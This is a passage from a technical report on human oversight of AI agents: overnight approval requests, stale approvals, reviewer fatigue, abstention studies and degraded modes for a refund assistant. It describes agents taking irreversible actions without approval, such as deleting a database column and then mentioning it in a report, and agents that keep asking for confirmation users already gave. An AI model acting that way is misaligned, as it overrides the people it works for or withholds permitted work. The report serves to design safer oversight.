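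Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks production migrations by default. The developer can clear some blocks by naming the action in the conversation, but the approval normally covers only that action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an ordinary session goes back to asking the user, so a developer who left one open overnight could find it waiting for an answer. An unattended run with nobody to ask keeps working without the blocked action.

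OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limits set in advance. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* explained in May 2026 that unattended runs start in a read-only sandbox, a confined environment where the agent can read files but not change them. The migration could not run there. A developer can widen the sandbox and turn approval requests off, and Codex then does what it can within the remaining limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a developer can also send requests to an automatic reviewer. If that reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

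The company LangChain makes LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangChain says that when a program asks for approval, LangGraph saves the program's state and waits indefinitely.

| Product | Nobody answers | Time limit | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, unattended with prompts off | Denies the request and continues | None needed | A stopped run can resume its unfinished turn |
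| Codex, unattended | Stays within its sandbox | A timed-out automatic review means no action | A later command can resume the session |
| LangGraph | Waits | None | On resuming, the interrupted step starts again from its beginning |

Other tools also leave the time limit to the developer. The sample code in Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* waits up to seven days for approval, sends a reminder after four hours and contacts a manager after 24. For a request made at 3 a.m., the reminder would go out at 7 a.m. and the manager would be contacted at 3 a.m. the following night, so the shop would do better to count working hours. OpenClaw, the agent from the deleted-email case, by default blocks a command that needs the user's approval if it cannot reach the user, though its owner can choose a looser setting.

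The model should be able to tell a denied request from an unanswered one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a 2026 guide to the software around a model, compares denying an unanswered request after a time limit, waiting indefinitely, and waiting with a single reminder. It favors never answering on the person's behalf while the software is running and, if a run stops, telling the model that nobody refused. Otherwise the agent may wrongly conclude that the developer considered the migration and rejected it, and plan the rest of the night accordingly. Claude Code's message that nobody can approve the request avoids this misunderstanding and lets the work continue.

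### Approvals for a state that has changed

Suppose the agent asks at 3 a.m. to delete the column of delivery notes because nothing has written to it for a year. At 8 a.m. a colleague releases a feature that stores customers' door codes there. At 9 a.m. the developer reads the request, which was right when the agent wrote it, and finds it reasonable. The developer approves it, and the agent deletes an hour of door codes.

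A request saved exactly as the agent made it can still be out of date by the time someone approves it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software stores the complete call, gives the agent a reference number so that it can do other work, and runs the stored call unchanged once someone approves it. This stops the agent from altering the request after approval, but the database can still change during the wait, possibly because of the agent's own work.

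LangChain advises developers to reread outside information such as prices, stock and policy after a long pause. For the migration, the software could store the facts the request depends on, such as the date of the last write to the column, and compare them with the database immediately before the deletion. If they differ, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again. An expiry time alone is cruder, since this request went out of date after five hours while another might stay valid for a month. The developer could also make the approval conditional, so that the agent deletes the column only if nothing has written to it since March.

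Because LangGraph restarts the step when the developer answers, a step that backs up the table before asking for consent will copy it again, and may overwrite the 3 a.m. version with the 9 a.m. one. LangChain therefore tells developers to put such actions after the request or make them idempotent.

The software can also apply an answer to the wrong request. If it tracks only one "current request", the developer may tap "allow" on a notification from 3 a.m. and approve a different request that the agent made at 4 a.m. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a method that gives each request its own identifier and rejects answers to requests that are unknown or already settled.

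Refusing overnight requests, as Claude Code can, avoids most of this, because a refused request cannot be approved later by mistake. The developer has to restart the work in the morning, but the agent then bases its new request on the current state.

### The backlog in the morning

If the agent made 40 requests overnight, the developer would need 80 minutes to review them carefully at two minutes each, but less than seven minutes at ten seconds each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that asks a person for approval five times a day with one that asks 500 times, where the reviewer is likely to approve a harmful action late in the sequence. Its results come from models of fatigue, not from tests on people.

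In the interviews and survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise said that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust, so the shop should be slow to give the agent more freedom because of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. The reports explain how approval goes wrong, but they cannot show how often this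 happens in ordinary use.

Overnight requests are harder to judge because the developer did not see the problem that led to them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in deployed products show only a one-line raw command. An overnight request should also record why the agent wanted the change, which data it affects and whether the shop can reverse it. The developer could then review the irreversible changes first, while still alert.

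Reducing the number of approval requests helps more than improving them. Anthropic has reported that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84%, which would reduce 40 requests to about six if the sandbox is configured correctly. The developer could also approve a whole plan at once, by asking the agent at 5 p.m. which migrations it expects to need and approving them before leaving. An approval given ten hours earlier still needs the same check against the current state as one that arrives late.

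Many products offer an automatic reviewer to stand in for the absent person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews commercial agents and observes that this is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little control over it. Such reviewers also miss things. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which automated systems overlooked some actions that went beyond what the user had permitted, when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

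The shop can test whether its approver still reads the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject, and occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal, which the software blocks even if the reviewer accepts it. The share of these proposals that the developer catches estimates d in the formula above. If d falls from 80% to 20%, the check on the 100,000-euro change is worth 1,000 euros instead of 4,000, which is less than the 2,000 euros in orders the shop would lose because of it.

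### The case for informed abstention

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents proceed too readily because their makers reward it. During training, human raters tend to prefer confident, finished answers. Tests score completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets the same credit as one that checked. Companies track completion rates, which fall whenever an agent stops to ask. The drawbacks of pausing are visible immediately, while the harm from an unauthorized action often comes later and is blamed on something else.

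Their alternative is informed abstention, a pause that blocks the next action, names what is missing and leads to a specific next step. They distinguish three causes:

- The agent lacks an input, such as which of two employees named Sarah should get a bonus. It asks for that detail.
- The agent cannot confirm the state of something, such as whether a server has restarted. It makes one limited check and hands over to a person if that fails.
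- The agent lacks authority for a binding or high-impact action. It states exactly what it would do and asks for consent.

The migration is a case of the third kind. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when agents should decline to act, does not count a warning given after the action as declining. An agent that deletes the column and then says in its morning report that nobody had approved the deletion has therefore not declined to act.

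Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea on simulated personnel and server tasks. In 120 scenarios something was missing and the agent should have stopped, and in 24 the user had already given clear approval. Each cell below shows the share of the 120 in which the system stopped, followed by the share of the 24 in which it completed the task.

| Model | No policy | Instructions in the prompt | Checks in the software |
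|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

All seven models in the study had their highest rate of correct stops with software checks. With instructions alone, GPT-4o and the Claude models kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

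The comparison in the table has three limitations. The prompt in the "no policy" condition included the instruction "Do not delay", which pushes agents to proceed. The version with software checks also had an extra instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed, which may explain part of the recovery in completed tasks. The 144 scenarios are variations on 24 originals, and if each original had equally many versions, the 24 approved tasks come from only four originals. The results support checks outside the model, as the experiments on lost instructions did, but the exact rates could easily change with other tasks.

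### When waiting does harm

Pausing can also cause harm. If an agent correctly declines to act at 3 a.m. and the disk fills at 5, the agent has still let the shop close. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian accept that stopping too often is a failure, but they measure it only where the user has already given approval. Their scenarios do not measure the harm from a justified pause that nobody ends. When the agent lacks authority, they recommend that it ask a person or hand over to one, but at 3 a.m. nobody is awake to read the message or to notice the harm from waiting right away.

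The objection is weaker against their design than against a complete stop, because informed abstention blocks one action and leaves the rest of the task open. The agent may be able to take a smaller, reversible step that the shop has already authorized, such as renting extra storage for up to 50 euros. That keeps the shop open until 9 without the migration, which the developer can still approve or reject. Someone has to set up and test the storage account and the spending limit beforehand.

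Some changes are both urgent and irreversible, and no smaller step will do. Either acting or waiting may then be better, depending on figures that an agent can hardly know at 3 a.m. For these changes, the shop needs a second person who can be reached by phone and knows the database well enough to refuse a request. If every agent in the company calls the same engineer, requests can queue up on a bad night, as they did at Waymo.

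## One boundary or several defined modes for an agent

To issue a refund, the assistant needs an approver, the shop's order database, the payment tool and a fraud check, which estimates how likely a claim is to be dishonest. Any of the four can be unavailable, alone or with others, and the shop has to decide how much the assistant may still do. It could stop the assistant whenever anything is missing, list the reduced set of actions allowed in each case, give the assistant only work that has a reliable fallback, or leave recovery to the assistant's own software.

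### One boundary and one stop

With a single boundary, the assistant works while all its dependencies work and stops when one fails. The shop has to test two states, running and stopped, and the two transitions between them. Four modes would have up to twelve transitions, since each mode can switch to any of the other three. An auditor reviewing a logged refund only has to check whether everything was working at the time. The assistant also never runs in a rare state that the staff hardly remember.

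*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and cloud services, supports part of this case. It recommends explicit stop rules that software can enforce mechanically, and treats knowing when to stop as part of the argument that a system is safe.

How much of the time the assistant can run depends on what the shop puts inside the boundary. Suppose the database, the fraud check and the payment tool each work 99% of the time, independently, and the supervisor works 40 of the week's 168 hours. All four are available at once 0.99³ × 40/168 ≈ 23% of the time, so an assistant that stopped whenever the supervisor went home would be off most of the week. A sensible designer would leave refunds above 200 euros to staff and no longer include the supervisor's availability in the boundary. The assistant would then run 97% of the time and stop for about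 five hours a week.

During those five hours, customers could not ask when an order would arrive, even if only the payment tool had failed. They would all turn to the staff at once. If each service worked 99.9% of the time, the stops would add up to half an hour a week, and few shops would need anything more elaborate.

### An envelope no wider than its fallback

Brettin and colleagues would let a remotely driven car operate only where its onboard stopping system works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* applies a similar idea to agents, defining five levels of autonomy partly by what takes over when the agent cannot continue. At the second-highest level, T3, a person takes over when the agent asks, and the draft identifies that handover as the source of risk. At the highest, T4, the system moves into a defined and tested safe state, and a person learns of it afterwards. If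 nobody has specified the fallback, the agent gets no level, and the company has to fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

The draft also argues that a T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. The San Francisco blackout makes this plausible. The strength of this position is that the shop settles the question before anything breaks, when there is time to think, instead of relying on the assistant to judge its remaining abilities during an outage.

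The rule restricts the shop much less than a vehicle operator if the fallback is to save refund claims and pay them later. A strict reading would limit the assistant to the workload that staff could take over, so if they can pay 100 refunds a day by hand, it could handle only 100 a day instead of 300. But saving claims for later requires only a place to record them. The rule then excludes only actions that the shop could not sort out afterwards if they stopped halfway.

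### Recovery left to the agent's software

Nobody can list every fault in advance, and the best response may depend on what the agent has already done. This is the main argument for letting the model, or the orchestrator (the software that decides which step runs next), choose how to recover. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cautious version of this approach for industrial plants. The agent selects an operating mode or new settings, and a separate validator built for that plant decides whether the choice is allowed.

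Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested an orchestrator that handles a fault in four steps:

1. It detects a signal, such as a timeout, an invalid argument or a rejected answer.
2. It infers the type of fault.
3. It chooses a response for that type, such as trying again, repairing the arguments, fetching fresh data or switching tools. A budget limits the number of attempts, the time and the cost.
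4. A verifier checks the result.

If the budget runs out, the orchestrator returns a partial answer and notes what is missing, as long as a partial answer is safe. If it isn't, the orchestrator hands the task over to someone else or stops.

The main test had 100 invented tasks, such as looking up orders and resolving contradictory documents. Each tool call had a set chance of a fault, from 0 to 50%. Babu and Agrawal compared their orchestrator with four simpler ones over 9,000 runs. In a separate test, the tools returned plausible but wrong results without an error.

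| Orchestrator | Tasks completed, all runs | Tasks completed, 40–50% fault rate | Undetected wrong answers, silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 70.1% | 49.3% | 15.2% |
| Retries only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 14.6% |
| Alternating reasoning and action | 94.1% | 85.7% | 13.2% |
| New plan after each failure | 93.8% | 85.2% | 15.5% |
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Self-healing helped most when agents had few recovery attempts. With one attempt, agents using self-healing completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for those that only retried. With five attempts, the rates were 100% and 99.2%. In a related test, removing the step that infers the type of fault lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, so matching the response to the fault seems to matter.

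The result for silent faults is weaker than it looks because the verifier checked answers against the tasks' own success criteria. A shop has no such criteria for live conversations. With the verifier switched off, the self-healing orchestrator did worse than all the others, with 17.6% undetected wrong answers.

Babu and Agrawal also wrote the tasks and the faults, and they acknowledge that these may favor their design. In the main test, a deterministic program replaced the language model. When they used a live model on 15 tasks with two runs each, all three orchestrators completed every run. In a similar test with the verifier turned off, one run out of 30 failed.

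The study is better evidence for planned responses than for improvisation, because the orchestrator chose its responses from a fixed table of fault types. In runs with at least one fault, it completed every task affected by stale data but only 75.3% of those affected by an unavailable tool. The tools in the test only looked things up or calculated, so a wrong recovery could not cause a duplicate payment. Babu and Agrawal recommend more conservative recovery, and possibly human confirmation, for tools that make purchases or change accounts.

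### Modes written down in advance

When a tool fails, an agent responds in some way, whether or not anyone planned the response. *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write*, an April 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, describes how unplanned responses arise. One engineer's code returns an empty value after an error, another's keeps retrying, and a third's returns yesterday's data without a label. Each choice may be defensible, but nobody has looked at them together. The post gives no sources for its claims about how companies fare, but the mechanism it describes is plausible.

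It proposes a one-page contract for each tool that lists the type of failure, how severe it is for the task, and what action to take. The same failure can need different responses depending on the task. If the order lookup returns data from two hours ago, the refund assistant can still tell a customer what a kettle cost, but not whether it has left the warehouse.

In *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, similarly recommends an automatic cutoff, or circuit breaker, for every outside dependency. Each cutoff is healthy, degraded or open, and the software stores its state where every agent can read it. AWS's example thresholds are 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, with a recovery attempt every 30 seconds.

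For a failed tool, AWS recommends a chain of fallbacks: an equivalent tool, then reduced operation, then a person. If the language model is unavailable, the agent switches to another model, and if several cooperating agents can't coordinate, a single agent does a simpler version of the job. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* advises developers to keep the order of fallbacks in the shared list of tools, so that it is updated along with the tools. It also warns against having no fallback, which leaves the agent able only to return an error or halt. This advice conflicts with using a single boundary, at least where the agent stops without offering an alternative.

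A fallback chain can make the shop refund a customer twice. Suppose the payment provider times out and the software sends the refund to a second provider. The second provider doesn't have the first one's idempotency keys, so it could pay the customer again if the first refund went through. The shop can safely use a second provider only for refunds it never sent to the first. AWS's advice to switch models has a less obvious risk, because a different model may miss faults that the usual one detects.

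AWS describes the state of each dependency, but leaves the developer to work out which actions the agent can still take when several fail together. It does warn against recovery mechanisms that work individually but fail when combined, and recommends quarterly drills.

### Operating domains and procedures for agents

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) beyond vehicles, arguing that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without saying where it will be used and by whom. The proposed domain includes the application, the people involved and the assets at stake, and its main purpose is to find hazards before deployment.

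Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the ODD while the agent is running. Their software first decides whether the agent is inside its domain, and the answer is always yes or no, which keeps the records easy to audit. Inside the domain, it then sets an autonomy envelope of three parts:

(L, Π, H)

L is the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and H the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. When conditions worsen, the envelope may only shrink. In one example, software stops a care home robot from visiting a room where a medical procedure is under way, but lets it use a dim corridor at limited speed.

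This combines a single outer boundary with several settings inside it, so a designer need not choose between the two. The position paper includes no experiment and lists graceful degradation among the unsolved problems. It favors a safety guarantee that weakens in proportion to how far conditions depart from those assumed, but concedes that nobody has a suitable measure of distance for the behavior of language models. It is hard to say how much further from normal a lost payment tool is than a lost fraud check, but easy to say which actions each loss rules out.

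*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* ties an agent's reliability claim to its level of autonomy, its domain, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. The claim no longer holds if the agent operates outside any of these conditions or if a critical control is removed. To make such a claim about a degraded mode, a firm would therefore have to describe and test that mode as well.

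Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest giving an agent a written operating procedure, as one would a junior employee. It would list the permitted tools and targets, the prohibited actions, the conditions for stopping or asking for help, and the steps that need a person's confirmation. Because the agent might not follow the procedure, they want developers to enforce it with permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

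### Four modes for the refund assistant

A simple rule can produce the assistant's procedure: it may take an action only when every dependency that the action needs is working.

| Action | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Log a ticket | None of the four |
| Report an order's status | Order database |
| Queue a refund for later | Order database |
| Pay a refund of up to 200 euros | Order database, fraud check, payment tool |
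| Pay a larger refund | Order database, fraud check, payment tool, approver |

Each of the four dependencies either works or doesn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations but only four modes. In 8 combinations the database is down, and the assistant can only log tickets. In another 6 the database works but the fraud check, the payment tool or both are down, with or without an approver, and the assistant can also report statuses and queue refunds. The last two combinations have all three services working, one with an approver and one without, and each is a separate mode. The last column uses the 99% figures from above.

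| Mode | Combinations | What the assistant may do | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Everything | 23% |
| Small refunds | 1 | Everything except larger refunds, which it queues | 74% |
| Queue | 6 | Report statuses, queue refunds, log tickets | 2% |
| Tickets | 8 | Log tickets | 1% |

There are only a few modes because the needs are nested. Each list in the first table either repeats the one above it or adds to it, so losing a dependency only moves the assistant to a more limited mode.

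The assistant spends most of the week in a reduced mode because the supervisor has gone home, so that mode will get regular use. The queue and ticket modes together cover about five hours a week, when an assistant with the sensible single boundary would be stopped. The extra modes give customers order statuses and a place in the queue during most of those hours, and they allow larger refunds while the supervisor is at work. This gain is modest, and the shop has to weigh it against the work of building and testing the modes.

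### How many modes the shop has to maintain

The modes no longer form a ladder when the actions' dependencies aren't nested. Suppose the shop adds an action that emails a return label, which requires the order database and the delivery company's system. Payments and the delivery company's system can each fail while the other works, so the 32 combinations of working and failed dependencies now give 7 modes. In the worst case, where each dependency has its own action, n dependencies give 2ⁿ modes.

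The software can cope with this because it does not need a list of modes. It looks up each action's dependencies and checks them. A test program can try all 6 actions in all 32 combinations (192 cases) in seconds. Testing what the language model tells customers in each mode takes much longer. At 50 trial conversations per mode, the label raises the total from 200 conversations to 350.

The shop can avoid most of that by leaving the label out of the modes. If the delivery company's system is down, the assistant logs a ticket for the label and otherwise continues as normal. Modes are worth maintaining for losses that affect payments or much of the conversation, but a small, harmless function can simply fail with an explanation.

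### Faults that go unnoticed

The rule is reliable only if the software's list of what is working is accurate. If the fraud check starts approving every claim, it still answers promptly, so AWS's example thresholds would not trip and the assistant would stay in full mode.

A single boundary has the same weakness, since it also depends on somebody noticing. But modes make it cheaper to act on a suspicion. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real, L the loss from carrying on if it is, and c the cost of reducing service for nothing. Switching pays if p·L > (1 − p)·c, or

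p > c / (c + L)

Suppose the shop would lose 2,000 euros by carrying on with a broken fraud check. If a needless full stop costs 600 euros in staff time, the shop should stop only when the probability that the check is broken exceeds 23%. If a needless hour in queue mode costs 60 euros, because customers just get their money later, the shop should switch to that mode at 3%. These amounts are invented, but a milder response always has a lower threshold. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend responses that grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging through a pause and a request for confirmation to isolating the system.

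A threshold helps only if something first raises suspicion, and Kraishan's rates show that agents' self-reports do this poorly. The range checks, second sources and test orders therefore have to update the list directly.

### Staff who do not know which mode is active

Suppose the assistant queues a refund while the payment tool is down, the customer phones, and an employee who thinks the whole system is down issues the refund by hand. When the tool comes back, the queued refund also goes through and the customer is paid twice. With a single boundary, the assistant would have stopped completely, and the employee would at least know that it had done nothing since.

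The shop can require staff to pay through the same queue, so that a manual payment removes the claim. The shop also has to show the current mode to staff and customers. AWS warns against fallbacks that lower quality without telling users. tianpan.co suggests a separate field in every reply that lists the missing tools, the age of the data and what the user should do. The code around the tools fills in this field, because a model may omit a fault from its own text. A website can display the notice whatever the model writes.

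All the assistant's conversations have to read the mode from one shared record. That record is another dependency, and if a conversation can't read it, the safe assumption is that only tickets are allowed.

### Pressure to keep running

It is easy to leave an assistant in a degraded mode if it still does something useful. After two weeks of queued refunds, staff may have adjusted their routine to the queue, and nobody presses the provider for a fix. A complete stop is so inconvenient that someone repairs the fault quickly, which is a serious argument for a single boundary.

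The pressure can also be to loosen controls. Before Christmas, with 900 refunds in the queue, a manager may suggest paying the small ones without the fraud check. That would give the assistant more freedom during a fault, as happened at PocketOS. Under *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, removing such a control would ordinarily void the shop's reliability claims.

Each mode can have a time limit and a named owner. In queue mode, for example, staff might start paying by hand after 24 hours, and the owner would have to decide each day whether to continue. The fraud-check rule, like the 200-euro limit, belongs in the payment code, and changing it should require a second person's review.

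### What a safe stop means for software

A program that stops can leave a money transfer in progress, a database record locked and a customer waiting for a reply that will never come, so ending it is no safer in itself than stopping a car in a live lane.

How to stop depends on what the assistant was doing. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) divides operations into read-only, reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. The software can abandon a lookup or undo a change to a ticket. A payment that has gone out is at best compensatable, meaning the shop can't undo it but can offset it, perhaps by asking the customer to return the money.

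Faults can strike between any two steps of a refund, and checking the dependencies at the start does not prevent this.

| When the fault strikes | State of the refund | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| After the fraud check, before the payment request | No money has moved | Queue the claim, and repeat the fraud check later |
| After the payment request, before a reply | Unknown | Mark the refund as unconfirmed and block any other payment for that order |
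| After the confirmation, before the database records it | Paid, but the order looks unpaid | Save the confirmation with the ticket, and update the order first when the database returns |

The last two rows work only if the software stores the claim and its idempotency key outside the order database. Otherwise, the failure that interrupts the refund also destroys the record of it.

A safe stop for the assistant then consists of these steps:

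1. The software refuses new payments and cancels any that it had scheduled.
2. It finishes or undoes each action in progress, or marks it as unconfirmed.
3. It releases locks and saves the claims, the keys and the reason for the stop.
4. It tells waiting customers what will happen next and alerts a member of staff.
5. It stays stopped until the conditions for a return are met.

The draft on reliability profiles calls for similar evidence at its highest level of autonomy. This evidence covers halting dangerous actions, preserving important data, rolling back changes and recovering fully.

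Logging a ticket "needs nothing" only because the shop built the ticket log to run without the four dependencies, and the log itself must still work. If the language model is down, the assistant can't log tickets, so the last resort should be an ordinary web form that writes to the same log.

### What to require before a return to normal

A single successful call is weak evidence that a service has recovered. If half of its requests still fail, a trial call succeeds half the time, and the assistant would then return to normal operation and soon fall back again. Five successes in a row would happen only 3% of the time at that failure rate. Ruling out a 10% failure rate with similar confidence takes 29 successes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At AWS's 30-second interval, that takes about 14 minutes. The assistant should therefore need more evidence to return to normal operation than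 to leave it.

A successful call also proves only that the service answers. What else the shop needs depends on the fault.

| What happened | Evidence before the return | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was away | The supervisor answers a request | Software |
| The payment tool dropped connections | A run of successful trial calls and a one-euro payment to the shop's own account | Software |
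| The database failed during refunds | No refund is still marked as unconfirmed | Software, with staff for mismatches |
| The fraud check approved everything | Known good and bad claims get the right result, and staff have reviewed refunds paid since the fault began | A person |
| A tool changed its format | The new version has passed the shop's tests | A person |

The case in the fourth row takes the most work to handle. The shop has to find out when the fault began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. The assistant's records for that period are as suspect as the fraud check's. For changed tools, Pan and colleagues note that evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid after a change to the model, a tool or a prompt, and they recommend retesting the affected parts.

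The shop needs to check the queued refunds before the software releases them. During a three-day outage, 900 might build up. Some customers will already have been refunded manually, others will have decided to keep the product, and an approval from Monday may no longer fit the claim. At a limit of 60 requests a minute and two calls per refund, the software could pay all 900 in half an hour, too fast for anyone to catch a systematic mistake. The shop could instead release ten, compare them with the provider's records, and release the rest if all ten match.
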